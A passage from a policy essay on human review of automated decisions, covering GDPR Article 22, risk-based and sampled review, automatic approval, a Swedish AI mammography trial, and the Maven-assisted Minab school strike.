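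A better argument for the easier test than general competitiveness is that a stricter one would make the contract exception nearly unusable, although legislators presumably wrote it to be used. If "necessary" meant that only a machine could do the work, hardly any organisation would qualify, because people could make almost any of these decisions if an organisation hired enough of them. The authorities' example of an employer with tens of thousands of applications avoids that result, but a company with 2,000 applications still cannot tell from it whether automation is allowed.

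Critics reply that the EU is removing protections in the name of simplification. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026), writes that "simplification should not be a cover for deregulation". EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. Their concern about the easier test is justified. If an automated decision can count as necessary even when a human could have made it, it is hard to see what would make one unnecessary, and organisations could justify automation merely because it is cheaper.

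The legislators could avoid both results by giving some weight to the number of cases and the seriousness of the decision. They could then expect a company that rejects 150 applicants for a permanent job to read their applications, without expecting a phone company to read 10,000 requests a day for a €10 contract.

### Reviewing only some cases

An authority that cannot review every case can, for example, have its staff review only those above a risk threshold. Canada sorts whole systems by their impact, but an authority can also sort individual cases within a system. If a tenth of the 10,000 cases exceed the threshold, 34 reviewers can spend 15 minutes on each.

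This works only if the authority measures risk well. Many programs produce a confidence score, but sending only low-scoring cases to human reviewers would miss errors made with high confidence. In the school cleaner's case, the program had high confidence when it counted her back pay as regular income. The threshold for review should therefore also depend on how much a mistake would hurt the person, so that a claimant who might lose her home gets a review even when the confidence score is high.

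The authority could also check a random sample. Each day, 14 people might examine 200 of the 10,000 cases, spending half an hour on each case. If 5 per cent of the program's results are wrong and the reviewers catch every mistake, they will find about ten a day. If a faulty update doubles the error rate, they will find about 20, which is too many to attribute to chance, so the authority would probably notice within a day.

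Sampling protects the other 9,800 claimants only indirectly. About 490 of them receive a wrong result on an ordinary day, and nobody looks at their files. The sample would not change their legal position under Article 22 either, because no person took part in deciding their claims. A simple random sample is also poor at finding faults that affect few people. If foreign documents appear in 1 per cent of cases, only about two such cases will be in each day's sample, and the program could mishandle them for weeks before anyone noticed a pattern. The authority can correct for this by sampling more heavily from small groups.

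The third method lets the program approve cases by itself but allows only a person to refuse them, as California does for medical care. If the program would approve eight cases in ten, the staff review 2,000 cases instead of 10,000, which 67 people can do. Most claimants also get their money sooner.

Automatic approval suits decisions in which a wrong approval does little harm, such as whether to pay for medical care. It does not suit gun licences, because a wrong approval may put other people in danger. It also fails when applicants compete for a fixed number of places. In the Italian teacher cases, whenever the program gave a post to one teacher, it denied that post to another.

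The authority could combine these methods by approving simple claims automatically, having people decide the proposed refusals, and checking a sample of the approvals for errors. Without the sample, staff would see only the proposed refusals and would not learn how often the program approves claims it should refuse.

### Breast screening in Sweden

A large medical trial suggests that sorting cases by risk can save work without worsening results. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. In the second group, the AI estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk went to two.

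*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers and colleagues, presented the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

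The medical news service ecancer reported in January that interim results from the trial had shown a 44 per cent reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. At two readings per woman, 100 women require 200 readings, and a 44 per cent cut leaves about 112. That is still more than one per woman, so the saving came almost entirely from the second reader. A radiologist still decided whether to call a woman back for further tests.

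Several conditions made this easier than most administrative decisions. The radiologists were experts who could see the whole image, and later diagnoses showed which cancers they had missed. Reading a mammogram a day or two late does little harm, so the clinics did not have to read less carefully to save time. The researchers also tested the whole procedure, including the people, as Green wants agencies to do before they adopt an algorithm.

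The trial shows that one procedure with human decisions was at least as good as another that needed far more human work. For a health service that wants to keep doctors in charge, this comparison is more useful than one with AI alone. But no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial does not show that the remaining radiologist was necessary, and it would not persuade someone who thinks the radiologists should be removed as well.

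### Maven and the Minab school

Military targeting puts far more pressure on human review, because speed can decide a battle and nobody can undo a mistaken strike. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

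A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval may have taken longer, because many teams can work at once and may have prepared some targets long before. If a person spent two hours checking each target, the work would take 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour shifts. A large military could staff those shifts, but whether it did so in this case is not publicly known.

Accounts of the Minab strike differ. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) in Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role,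 if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported that month.

These statements could all be true. Software can work as its maker intended and still display an old record of a building that has since become a school, and a person can then make the final decision based on that record. Amodei's point that a human decides is therefore compatible with over-reliance on AI, since people who rely too much on a system still give the order themselves. If the person who approved the strike had only the information Maven displayed, and no recent image of the site, they would have had little chance of noticing that the record was out of date.

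If people did ignore warnings, the failure was different, because somebody had the right information but either it did not reach the person who decided or that person did not act on it. Another approval at the end would not necessarily have prevented this. A rule suspending a strike until someone has resolved the warning might have helped.

The need for speed is a weaker excuse for skipping checks on a building than on an incoming missile. A crew defending a ship against a missile has seconds to respond. A building doesn't move, so staff can check it against recent images days or weeks before an attack and remove it from the list if they are unsure. A commander may want to hit many buildings in the first hours, before the enemy can move people or weapons out of them. But that is a reason to check them earlier, not to skip the check, and the number of children killed at Minab shows how much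 harm a check can prevent.

It is still unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed one that people had chosen, how old the intelligence was, and whether Claude processed any of it. It is also not known who approved the strike, what that person saw, or how long the review took. If the military kept a log like the one in the school cleaner's case, it could contain most of these details. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026.
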